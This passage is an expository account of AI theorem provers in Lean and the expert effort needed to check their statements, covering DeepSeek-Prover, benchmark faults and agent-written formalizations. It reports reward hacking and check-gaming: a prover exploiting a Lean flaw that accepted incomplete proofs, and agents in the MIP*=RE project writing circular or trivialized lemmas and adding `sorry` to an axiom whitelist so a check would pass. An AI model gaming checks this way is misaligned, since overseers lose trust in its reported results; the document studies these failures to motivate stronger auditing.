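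Version 1.5 also changed how the model searches. AlphaProof proposes one tactic at a time and receives Lean's response before proposing the next. DeepSeek's first version wrote the whole proof without this feedback, so an early mistake could spoil the rest. In version 1.5, Lean checks the complete proof, and the program deletes everything from the first error onward. It then adds Lean's description of the remaining goals as a comment, and the model continues from there.

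A tree search chooses where to resume a proof and need not return to the point of the last error. Complete proofs are rare, so a search rewarded only for them would get little feedback. DeepSeek added a reward for exploring new proof states, which the paper compares to curiosity. With the tree search, the best miniF2F score rose from 60.2 to 63.5 percent.

### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

Ren, Shao and colleagues built the third version, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters. General-purpose models of the time were poor at writing complete Lean proofs but could often plan them. DeepSeek therefore had V3 write a plan in ordinary language and a Lean sketch of the main steps, with `sorry` in place of each step's proof.

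The first problem of the 1992 IMO shows how this works. It asks for all integers 1 < *p* < *q* < *r* such that (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1)(*r* − 1) divides *pqr* − 1. The answers are (2, 4, 8) and (3, 5, 15). The finished V2 model's sketch of the proof looks roughly like this:

```
have h₂ : p ≥ 2 := by sorry
have h₃ : q ≥ 3 := by sorry
have h₄ : r ≥ 4 := by sorry
have h₅ : (p, q, r) = (2, 4, 8) ∨ (p, q, r) = (3, 5, 15) := by sorry
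exact h₅
```

Each `have` line is a subgoal. When DeepSeek prepared its training data, a smaller 7-billion-parameter prover attempted each subgoal as a separate theorem, with the earlier subgoals as extra hypotheses. For example, to prove `h₃`, it would have to show that *q* ≥ 3 given the original conditions and *p* ≥ 2, which follows immediately because *q* is an integer larger than *p*.

Nearly all the difficulty is in proving `h₅`, which needs its own intermediate steps. Let *k* be the quotient of *pqr* − 1 by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1)(*r* − 1). The bounds in `h₂` to `h₄` imply that *k* is less than 2 × 3/2 × 4/3 = 4, so *k* is 1, 2 or 3. The case *k* = 1 is impossible. If *k* = 2, then *p* must be 3 and the equation becomes (*q* − 4)(*r* − 4) = 11, which gives *q* = 5 and *r* = 15. If *k* = 3, then *p* must be 2 and the equation becomes (*q* − 3)(*r* − 3) = 5, which gives *q* = 4 and *r* = 8.

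Once every subgoal has a proof, a program replaces the `sorry`s with those proofs, and Lean checks the whole proof. If a subgoal is false or unhelpful, the combined proof fails or is never completed, so nobody has to judge whether the plan was sensible. V2's plan for this problem contains several slips. One is the claim that (3*q* − 6)(4*r* − 8) equals −47, when the equation directly before it makes that product 0. This error does not appear in the Lean proof, which fills about ten pages of the paper for a statement of three lines.

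DeepSeek collected hundreds of problems that the small prover could not solve directly but could solve in pieces. It trained the large model on V3's plans together with the combined proofs, then trained it further with the same accept-or-reject reward as in version 1.5. In each training step, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and Lean checked all 8,192. The model often departed from its own plan, so early in training DeepSeek also penalized proofs that omitted a planned subgoal.

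V2's score depends on its sampling budget, the number of attempts it gets at each problem. A problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Attempts per problem | miniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% |
| 32 | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 88.9% |

At the largest budget, the 244 test problems could require up to 2 million candidate proofs. Such budgets are practical because no person has to read the failures. On PutnamBench, which is much harder, V2 solved 47 of 657 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, though the paper first reported 49.

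### How 49 became 47

Some of V2's reported proofs were invalid. Within a day, Lean users noticed that two sample solutions in the paper's appendix were incomplete. Their discussion, *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), traced the problem to a flaw in the older version of Lean that DeepSeek used. In certain cases, that version gave no warning about an incomplete proof and never passed it to the kernel. DeepSeek's program counted these proofs as successes because Lean gave no warning, so training could reward the model for writing more of them. The kernel itself was sound, as Rute (2025) points out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, and newer versions of Lean had already fixed the flaw.

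The sample solutions came from a small version of V2. The original paper credited this model with solving 13 PutnamBench problems that the large model had missed, and described a recurring technique in its proofs as a skill the model had discovered. According to participants in the discussion, DeepSeek acknowledges in its revised paper that the small model used the flaw on several problems. DeepSeek also removed one proof from its published solutions to miniF2F's validation problems, which are separate from the test set.

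Finding the cause took several people a few days, but nobody has to repeat that work for each new proof, so this kind of repair belongs to the shared cost *F* in the earlier formula. Rute notes that the `#print axioms` command would have exposed the bad proofs, because Lean had no record of the theorems they were supposed to prove. One participant recommended that laboratories use the strictest available checker during training, since a model that learns by trial and error will use any weakness it finds.

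The count fell from 49 to 47 for a different reason. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran the large model's 49 proofs through a stricter checker called SafeVerify, and all of them passed. He then compared the formal statements with the English problems and found mistakes in two statements that made the problems much easier than intended. DeepSeek had sent him the proofs by early May, and he reported the result on June 3. The discussion doesn't include how many hours the reading took.

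This is a small real example of the selection effect from the first section. If those two were the only statements with such mistakes, they made up 0.3 percent of the benchmark but accounted for 4 percent of the accepted proofs. Their share was higher among the accepted proofs because the mistakes made them easy to prove, while V2 failed on more than nine in ten of the other problems.

DeepSeek's new benchmark, ProverBench, had more serious errors. Lean users found that some of its 325 problems were false and others vacuously true. Rute listed places to look for errors. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero gives zero instead of an error. Problems written in English can also be ambiguous: "let *x* and *y* be two numbers" may or may not mean that they are different. Rute suggested that DeepSeek check ProverBench with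 the tests from its first paper, which would find many of the false and contradictory statements with little effort. For the trickier ones, he suggested writing a proof by hand.

Since then other researchers have automated more of this checking. *ProofGate*, a tool presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, inspects the axioms behind each proof, looks for forbidden tactics and tries to disprove the statement. It also scores how well the Lean statement matches the English. Experts can use that score to decide which statements to read first, but it is a model's estimate, and the kernel can't confirm it.

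### The end of miniF2F

*Goedel-Prover-V2* soon beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2's record, reaching 90.4 percent on miniF2F with a model about a twentieth of the size. The model used Lean's error messages to correct its own proofs. It also solved 86 PutnamBench problems with at most 184 attempts at each. Leading provers now routinely solve over 99 percent of miniF2F, so the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them.

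A score that high also depends on the people who corrected the benchmark. With 244 test problems, a prover can fail on at most two and still exceed 99 percent, so nearly all of the statements have to be provable, which was not always the case. Ren and colleagues corrected three miniF2F statements. One was meant to express that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*², but a misplaced bracket had moved the "+ 1" outside the sum, so for *n* = 2 the statement became 3 = 4. Other groups made their own corrections, and the field ended up with several incompatible versions. Rute believed Harmonic's was the cleanest, probably because the company had privately proved every problem in it.

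Provers also solved most of PutnamBench within months. In December 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88 percent of it, and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* solved 637 of its 672 problems, at an average of $54 and about five hours per solved problem. AxiomProver, a system of several cooperating agents, solved all 12 problems of that month's Putnam competition, eight of them before the contest ended. One of its proofs ran to 1,333 lines, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

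Joseph Myers had warned about this stage when V2 came out. A few faulty statements make little difference to a prover that solves 49 problems out of 657, but once provers solve 80 or 90 percent, the faults may account for many of the problems left unsolved. Myers thought a 10 percent error rate was already pretty good for a benchmark whose authors had not formalized the solutions. A proof costs $54, so an hour of a specialist's time spent on the statement may well cost more than the proof.

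### A trained grader in place of Lean

DeepSeekMath-V2 works entirely with proofs in ordinary language rather than formal statements. DeepSeek first trained a grader, starting from proofs scored by human experts, to list a proof's faults and give it a score. Because a grader can give a bad proof the right score while listing faults that aren't there, a further check tested whether the faults were real. DeepSeek then trained a proof writer with the grader's scores as its reward, and encouraged it to find and repair faults in its own work before submitting. As the writer improved, repeated runs of the grader replaced the experts in labeling new and harder proofs.

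MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Pushes Open-Source Math AI to Olympiad Heights* reported that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It did not need the problems translated into Lean, which is an advantage over the provers, whose developers often chose problems to suit Lean. When DeepSeek formalized 15 problems from a recent American high-school contest for ProverBench, it left out geometry, combinatorics and counting because they can be cumbersome to state. On a benchmark devoted to combinatorics, V2 could attempt 77 of the 100 problems and solved 12. A grader that reads English can at least try to grade anything a mathematician can write down, including work that depends on definitions nobody has yet put into Lean.

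But it can also accept a wrong proof, and large sampling budgets make this worse. Suppose that a grader wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of bad proofs, independently each time, and that the writer cannot solve the problem at all. The chance that at least one of *k* bad attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If *f* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is about 3 percent for 32 attempts and over 99.9 percent for 8,192. Grading the same proof many times reduces random errors. It helps less against a persuasive but wrong argument, because the argument may fool the grader every time, and training rewards the writer for finding such arguments. V2 found a weakness even in a formal checker, but a corrected checker could separate the valid proofs from the invalid ones without anyone reading them. If a trained grader has a blind spot, its developers have no kernel to recheck the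 proofs it accepted, so someone has to reread them.

Experts therefore spend their time differently with each method, as they did at the 2025 olympiad. With Lean, they spend it on the statement and its definitions, whereas a person using a trained grader who needs to be sure of a particular result has to read its whole proof.

An institution could instead check a sample and accept the remaining risk. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of accepted proofs are wrong, experts would have to read about 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. At an hour each, that would take 300 hours. They would probably have to repeat the check for harder problems or a new model, since the error rate could be different. Even a sample with no errors would not show that any particular unread proof is correct.

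## Collaborative formalization projects

Proof assistants also let people rely on one another's work without reading it. Since the early 2000s, large groups have used them to formalize theorems whose proofs were too long for a few people to handle. At first people wrote nearly all of the code themselves, which took far more expert time than checking the finished proof. In 2026 AI agents began to write entire projects, which left people to supervise them and check the statements and definitions.

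### How a blueprint divides a proof

A project usually starts with a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language that breaks the proof into definitions and short lemmas. Many Lean projects use a tool by Patrick Massot and others that links each item to its Lean version and draws a dependency graph, colored to show which items are finished. A few experts settle the definitions and write the formal statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Contributors then choose lemmas and replace each `sorry` with a proof.

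Suppose a theorem T follows from two lemmas, A and B. One person can derive T from A and B while two others prove the lemmas, and none of them has to understand the others' proofs. As with the subgoals in DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a misstated lemma can delay the work but cannot invalidate a completed proof of T, so an expert deciding whether to accept T can ignore the lemmas. Organizers still have good reason to review them, because a misstated one can waste weeks of a contributor's time.

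Contributors to a Lean project don't have to trust each other, even if they are strangers, because the kernel checks their proofs. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) note in *The Equational Theories Project* that a traditional collaboration usually has fewer than ten members, who share a background and cross-check each other's work. Polymath projects, which invited anyone to help solve a research problem online, needed moderators to review and combine the contributions.

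### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18, or about 74 percent, of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculations. The journal assigned twelve referees, who worked on it for years until they "became exhausted and quit", as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The full proof appeared in 2006, although the referees had not fully certified it.

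By then Hales had started the Flyspeck project to bypass them. It ran from 2003 to 2014, with main groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, and produced about 500,000 lines in two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* by Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), has 22 authors. They made the blueprint's chapters as independent as possible and split long proofs into short lemmas so many people could work at once.

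The team also made the final statement easy to check. Density is normally a limit of ratios of volumes, which a reader can understand formally only by way of measure theory. The formal statement counts balls instead. It represents a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set *V* of their centers, any two of which are at least 2 apart. It then says that for every packing there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, the number of centers within distance *r* of the origin is at most

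π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

A container of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of one ball, so it would take π*r*³/√18 balls to fill π/√18 of it. The second term allows for effects at the container's surface, which become negligible as *r* grows. The definitional depth is very low because a reader only needs to know what distance, counting and π mean.

Rerunning the main part of the proof takes about five hours on an ordinary processor, but one set of inequalities takes about 5,000 processor-hours. The team as a whole checked all the parts, as did an anonymous referee and Josef Urban, one of the 22 authors, individually. No single program checked the whole proof. The main theorem in HOL Light assumes a classification of certain graphs that the Munich group proved in Isabelle, so a careful reader must also confirm that the assumption matches the theorem proved in Isabelle.

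The project's 20 work-years come to 40,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year, a rate of about 12 lines an hour. The twelve original referees would each have had to work on the proof full-time for 20 months to match that total. Formalization therefore saved reviewers' time but probably increased the total expert time. The extra time gave much greater certainty. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one, and reworked the proof so thoroughly that Hales and colleagues do not claim to have verified the original.

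### Three projects in Lean

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked on the Xena blog for a formal check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He was not completely sure of the proof. The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, a new framework for combining algebra with topology. A team led by Johan Commelin finished the formalization in July 2022, and *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the major results built on Lean's library. Stating the theorem, unlike stating Kepler's conjecture, required many definitions that the library lacked. The team therefore included a folder of examples to show that its definitions behaved as mathematicians would expect, which is a way to check definitions besides reading them.

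The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) project was much faster, taking about three weeks in late 2023. It formalized a new proof by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao that a set which grows little when its elements are added together must be closely related to a subgroup. Tao posted lists of open tasks on the Lean chat forum and recorded by hand who had claimed each one. He found the mathematically interesting parts fairly easy to formalize. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the "technical obvious steps" took longest, especially facts about independent random variables. Much of the labor in early formalization consisted of experts spelling out steps that other experts would accept without comment.

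The Equational Theories Project ran from September 2024 to April 2025 and had more than fifty contributors, who had no known proof to follow. They studied magmas, which are sets with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into one, and laws such as *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. For every pair among 4,694 short laws, they asked whether each magma that obeys one must obey the other. For example, commutativity does not imply associativity, because averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. Averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 1 gives 1/2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 1 gives 1/4.

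The project determined whether each of the 22,028,942 implications was true or false. A computer search through magmas with at most four elements disproved 96 percent of the false ones. By contrast, one disproof took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Software assigned the tasks, compiled each submission and ran extra checkers on it, including a separate implementation of Lean's kernel. Maintainers then reviewed the submission.

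Experts had very little to read per result, because all 22 million results use the same definition of a magma and the same list of laws. However, Lean directly checked only about 600,000 of them. Programs outside Lean derived the rest, for instance by combining "law 1 implies law 2" and "law 2 implies law 3" into "law 1 implies law 3". Most of the results therefore also rely on those programs being correct. Bolan and colleagues think that a single Lean theorem could in principle cover all the results.

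They also found that the project needed more maintainers than it had at the start. Maintainers review the definitions, which the kernel cannot do, and the small initial team made some poor choices that were hard to undo later. Contributors developed a theory of free magmas before anyone noticed that Lean's library already had one.

### Mathlib as review paid for in advance

Mathlib, which began in 2017, exists partly to prevent such duplication. By October 2026 it had 2.5 million lines, nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors, according to Hales. A maintainer must approve every addition. The kernel has already checked the proofs, so reviewers can concentrate on whether the definitions are well designed, the theorems are general enough and the code is in the right place.

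This work is expert checking done in advance. If each of Mathlib's 100,000 definitions took half an hour to review, the total would be 50,000 hours, or 25 working years, which is more than Flyspeck took. But in the formula from the first section, this moves time from *D* to the shared term *F*, so the expert time per theorem falls as more people build on the library.

*F* recurs, though, as Lean changes. When Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, the community spent ten months converting about a million lines, and new versions of Lean still come out every month. Reviewers save some time with linters, programs that look for common problems. One prototype linter flags subtraction of natural numbers, a common source of mistakes.

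Mathlib's reviewers have struggled to keep up with contributions for years, and Commelin reported difficulties with the queue as early as 2022 (*mathlib organization*). The library had 11 maintainers in 2019 (*The Lean mathematical library*, 2019) and about 30 in 2025, many of them volunteers. To lighten their work, another 49 experienced members can recommend contributions for approval (Rothgang, *Scaling mathlib*, 2025). Still, Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open contributions in 2025.

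Many of those were probably waiting for their authors or for other changes, not for a reviewer. The library's own roadmap, which *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites, gives a better measure. The roadmap puts the review backlog at about 300 contributions and the median wait at about two weeks. That is quick compared with most mathematics journals, but the roadmap describes the review queue as the main constraint on Mathlib's growth.

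AI adds to the review queue because it can write code much faster than maintainers can review it. *Autoformalizing the calculation of π₃(S²)* (2026) describes using OpenAI's Codex to formalize a result in topology in Agda, another proof assistant, and calls the code far too verbose and poorly documented for Agda's library. The team planned to review the code thoroughly before library maintainers did, and to contribute to the refereeing.

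Xie and colleagues tested whether AI could take over some reviewing. They collected almost 16,000 versions of past Mathlib contributions, all of which compiled, and asked models to judge which were ready to merge. On a balanced sample of 1,000, Codex with GPT-5.4 correctly classified 92 percent of the versions Mathlib had accepted but only 12 percent of those that contributors later revised or Mathlib never accepted. Because it approved nearly everything, it would not be much help as a reviewer. Newer models may do better. The test covers style and organization as well as meaning, so it does not measure how often a model would miss a wrong definition.

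*Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, discusses a proposal by Kim Morrison and Commelin to keep most AI-written mathematics out of Mathlib and put it in a separate library called "merely true". This would protect maintainers' time, but unreviewed definitions would still count toward *D* for anyone who relied on them.

### Agents write the proofs

The clearest example of the new division of labor concerns MIP\* = RE, a theorem in quantum complexity theory. A referee with limited computing power questions two provers who have unlimited computing power and share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. The theorem implies that the referee can verify a "yes" answer to any question that some program would eventually answer "yes", such as whether a given program halts.

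One step of the proof tests whether the provers are answering from a single polynomial. In the main version, the referee picks a random point, asks one prover for a polynomial along a line through it and the other for the value at the point, and checks that the answers agree. It is hard to show that provers who usually pass must be using something close to one polynomial. A gap in the analysis of an earlier test had affected several results, including the original proof of MIP\* = RE, so the proof now uses this test instead. The new analysis was a natural candidate for formalization.

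*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents formalized the theorem in 63 days, though work on the repository lasted 110 days in all. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean and used about 30 billion tokens. People set the goals, decided what to do when the source paper and the Lean code disagreed, and audited the result.

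The agents often made a file compile without proving what the paper claimed. One lemma needed measurements close to a given one, but an agent's version allowed an unrelated measurement on a one-dimensional space. Another was supposed to prove that two expressions were equal, but the agent had defined the first as the second, and this went unnoticed for 29 days. An early version of the main theorem took its own conclusion as one of its hypotheses. The kernel accepts all of these proofs because each one establishes its formal statement.

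Such shortcuts also made progress hard to measure. In late April, only the main theorem still contained a `sorry`, but 114 of the blueprint's 283 target items remained unsettled. As the team restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry`s rose from one to ten before falling to zero on 23 May. The team also wrote programs to look for assumptions that resembled conclusions, and for names such as "Bridge" and "Package" that agents tended to give to unproved material. On 20 May an agent added `sorry` to the list of axioms that an automated check expected, so that the check would pass. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later, before it reached the main version of the code.

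Most of these errors were in lemmas and could only have wasted time. A flaw in the main statement or its definitions would have been much more serious, so an author of the original paper audited the main theorem and, with the rest of the team, traced its definitions down to Lean's primitives. The team later exported the theorem and the definitions it needs to one file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator, the tool described in the first section, confirmed that the proof matches that file, so an outside reader can ignore the rest of the library.

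Lu and colleagues describe the audit but do not say how many hours it took. It almost certainly took far longer than the few minutes needed to read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though Anthropic's proof of that theorem is about a hundred times as long.

The audit also required knowledge of the subject. The published theorem requires a parameter *k* to be at least *md*, where *m* is the number of variables and *d* is a bound on the degree. The formal proof required *k* to be positive and at least 400*md*. Someone had to decide that these changes corrected the paper without weakening its result. The project produced 25 notes on apparent disagreements with the paper, and people had to rule on them. The formula for *H* leaves out this expert supervision because it happens while agents write the proof, not when someone decides whether to accept it.

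Attempting a proof also tested the statement, because the missing conditions were found when the printed argument failed. Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems discussed in the next section, lacks this check on its statements.

The later stages went faster. With newer models, the same system formalized a second component of the MIP\* = RE proof in about 300 hours of working time, producing another 118,732 lines. Thomas Vidick, who co-authored the original proof, then used the first library to complete a formal proof of the whole theorem.

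Other systems leave even the blueprint to AI. In *LeanMarathon* by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), people specify only the target theorems. One agent writes the blueprint, another compares the Lean version of each target with the intended statement before the proving starts, and others prove or repair the lemmas. The reviewing agent cannot edit the blueprint, so it cannot get rid of a problem by changing the statement. The system formalized seven theorems from two research papers and proved 258 lemmas and theorems in total. To accept the results, a person would have to read the seven targets and their definitions.

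### Archives maintained by AI

Lean Pool uses AI for the review as well. It is a collection of completed formalizations that AI agents find, import and maintain, though people can also submit their own. Ilin (2026) reports in *Lean Pool* that the collection has 211 projects and 3.2 million lines, which makes it larger than Mathlib. People wrote the proofs in 70 projects, AI wrote those in 102, and the other 39 are mixed. Ilin wrote one page of the paper, and AI wrote almost all of the rest.

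When the archive moved to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of its 191 projects at the time stopped compiling, and agents led the repairs. Mathlib's maintainers would struggle to match this pace of maintenance. Using agents removes much of the upkeep that makes *F* large in a human-run library.

Automated checks reject projects that contain `sorry` or use axioms beyond the standard three. A language model then checks whether each formal statement matches the intended result. The median review cost about 20 cents at first, but the median for six later reviews on a newer service was about $89 worth of computation. Most reviews approved the submission, but Ilin did not have experts grade the reviews, so their error rate is unknown.

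An entry in Lean Pool therefore offers less assurance than one in Mathlib, although the same kernel checks both. The proof is just as reliable, but a person may never have compared the statement with the original theorem. Errors in definitions can also spread, because some projects build on others. For example, the PFR project uses the archive's entropy library. Lean Pool lists 837 main results. At half an hour each, an expert could read all the statements in about 420 hours, but those that depend on many new definitions would take longer.

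## Formal Conjectures: what it takes to check a statement

Lean Pool relies on a language model to compare formal statements with their originals. Formal Conjectures, a repository that Google DeepMind released in May 2025, requires people to do this. It collects formal statements of research problems and leaves most of the proofs to others, so its reviewers spend their time checking that the statements match the originals, which a proof assistant cannot do.

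### The repository and its reviewers

Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, count 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems.

| Kind of statement | Number | Share with a formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Open research problems | 1,642 | None |
| Solved research problems | 2,923 | 42% |
| Tests of definitions | 2,144 | 98% |
| Basic results about new definitions | 608 | 98% |
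| Textbook results | 242 | 65% |

Nearly half of the statements come from problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogs more than 1,200 of these problems on a website. Another 1,800 statements concern the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). One problem can produce several statements, such as special cases or alternative readings.

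People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Before the release, outside experts including Kevin Buzzard and Johan Commelin audited the first set of problems. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand but now mostly use AI tools. Reviewers use language models to compare statements with their sources. DeepMind runs AlphaProof, its olympiad prover, on new submissions and regularly on the rest of the collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs.

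The tests and basic results, which make up 36.4 percent of the repository, are meant to catch bad definitions. For example, contributors who defined the density of a set of whole numbers also proved what the density of the even numbers is. If the definition were wrong, that proof would probably fail.

Such tests are important because the repository has 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. Joseph Myers counted over 4,000 lines of them in December 2025, in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users. A single statement uses few of these definitions, if any, but someone has to confirm that the ones it uses are correct.

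Problems that require the solver to fill in an answer need a further precaution. Suppose the question is "what is 1 / 2 × 2?" The correct answer is 1 if the solver writes a rational number, but 0 if the solver writes a natural number, because Lean then rounds 1 / 2 down to 0. The repository therefore fixes the type of the answer in advance, so the solver cannot change the correct answer by choosing a different type.

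### Three levels of misformalization

Firsching and colleagues sort misformalizations by whether the fault lies in the translation into Lean, in details the source leaves unstated, or in the source itself.

One contributor made a translation error when defining polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

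The original definition requires the coefficient of every power of the variable to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial meets the definition. Any theorem about such polynomials would be vacuously true. The corrected version requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

An underspecified source is correct as specialists read it but omits something they take for granted. In Problem 58 on his list of problems, the mathematician Ben Green takes two sets *A* and *B* of whole numbers from 1 to *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members, and asks whether some member of *A* plus some member of *B* must be composite. The first Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upward. But if *N* = 1 and both sets contain only the number 1, the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green meant the question for sufficiently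 large *N*, and the corrected statement includes that condition.

In Erdős problem 728, the source itself was at fault. It asks whether there are whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* and *b* both larger than ε*n*, such that *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! and

*a* + *b* > *n* + *C* log *n*

Taking *a* = *b* = *n* answers this immediately for any ε below 1. Both products equal *n*! × *n*!, and 2*n* exceeds *n* + *C* log *n* once *n* is large. The question was meant to concern *a* + *b* only slightly above *n*, so the corrected statement adds an upper limit of *n* + *C*′ log *n*, where *C*′ is any constant larger than *C*. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as open but minor. According to *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026), the solution answers a strengthened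 version because the original wording is ambiguous.

Formalization also exposed a fault in Erdős problem 978. The problem concerns a polynomial *f* of degree *k* that has whole-number coefficients and does not factor. The original question was whether *f*(*n*) is "(*k* − 2)-power-free" for infinitely many *n*, meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides *f*(*n*). If *k* = 3, the answer is no. A 1-power-free number has no prime factors, so *f*(*n*) would have to be 1 or −1, and *f* takes those values only finitely often.

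A less obvious failure occurs at *k* = 5. Let

*f*(*n*) = *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)(*n* + 4) + 8

This polynomial does not factor. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, so *f*(*n*) is too. Since 8 = 2³, *f*(*n*) is never 3-power-free, and the answer is no for a reason that has little to do with what Erdős was asking. After several attempts at formalization, the question has three added conditions: *k* must be greater than 3, *k* must not be a power of two, and no prime to the power *k* − 2 may divide every value of *f*. The condition on powers of two also appears in a related theorem that Erdős proved in 1953, which Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* states separately.

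### 291 corrections and an audit

Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations. Of these, 252 (87 percent) were translation errors, 23 came from unstated conventions, and 16 came from faults in the source. In 140 cases, the largest group, the translation misrepresented the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean treats an object or operation, as in the definition of odd coefficients.

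A Lean expert can usually fix a translation error by reading the source more carefully. Fixing the other errors takes someone who knows the problem's intended meaning. The 87 percent probably overstates how much of the work a Lean expert could do alone, because it includes only errors that someone noticed, and a missing convention is harder to notice than a missing hypothesis. For the same reason, the 291 corrections can't be used to calculate an error rate.

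After the release, Firsching and colleagues audited 100 statements drawn at random from those not labeled open and found 14 unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. All 14 had passed human review. Myers had called a 10 percent error rate pretty good for a benchmark of this kind, so 14 percent is not unusually bad. But the audit shows that one review by qualified people is not enough to ensure that a statement means what was intended.

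Because the sample had only 100 statements, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 8 to 22 percent for all unfaithful statements and about 1 to 8 percent for weakened ones. Firsching and colleagues also call the observed 14 percent a lower bound, since the audit may have missed some unfaithful statements.

The error rate for research problems could be higher. The sample included 43 tests and basic results, nearly all of which have formal proofs. If all 14 errors were among the other 57 statements, about a quarter of those would be wrong. The audit did not cover open problems, which may have more errors than solved ones because nobody has tested their statements by completing a proof.

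The three weakened statements matter most to someone deciding whether to accept a result, because the kernel would accept a proof of something weaker than the original problem. DeepMind therefore has people inspect the statement again whenever a system produces a claimed solution to an open problem. Only the few statements with a proof to accept get this second reading, but for them the reading time *r* in the earlier formula should allow for at least two readings. Firsching and colleagues do not report how many hours the reviews or the audit took, so their figures measure how reliable expert checking is but not how long it takes.

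### Provers as auditors

When AlphaProof proves or disproves an entry in the repository, people inspect the result and usually find that the statement was misformalized. An unexpectedly easy proof or disproof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

Erdős problem 124, about sums of distinct powers of given numbers, drew wide attention to this in November 2025. The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the repository's statement to Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which proved it within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), another discussion among Lean users, Buzzard responded that someone who knew the problem should confirm the statement before "everyone goes crazy". The statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

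Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which Bloom compared to a competition problem, and its proof did not appear to apply to the harder version in the original 1996 paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody had noticed this before. It took an expert on Erdős's problems to identify which version Aristotle had solved.

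Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested the repository's Erdős statements more systematically in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They ran a system called AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in the repository. A language model drafts a Lean proof with gaps, revises it using Lean's error messages, and can send individual gaps to AlphaProof. Other models rank the drafts to decide which to develop. The system solved nine of the 353, for a few hundred dollars each, and experts on the team checked the statement after each success.

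Two of these problems depended on the meaning of "density". The density of a set is the share of the numbers from 1 to *N* that belong to it, as *N* grows. That share may never settle on one value. For the numbers whose first digit is 1, it keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9, so the set has no natural density, but has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9.

The choice between these meanings matters in part (i) of Erdős problem 741. If the sums within a set *A* have positive density, the question is whether *A* can always be split into two parts, *A*₁ and *A*₂, so that the sums within each part do too. The repository first used natural density, and experts changed the wording to upper density after Nexus settled that version. Nexus disproved the first version and proved the second, while the version with lower density is still open, according to Adamczewski and Bloom (2026)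 in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

Even the number of problems solved depends on such choices. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements cover seven problems and Nexus unambiguously resolved only four of them. The others were parts or variants of a problem, or depended on interpretation.

Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can say what it means. Nexus solved a version of problem 57 on Green's list in which certain functions take real values. Green then told the team that he had meant complex values. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the complex version, people stated it formally, and Nexus proved that it worked.

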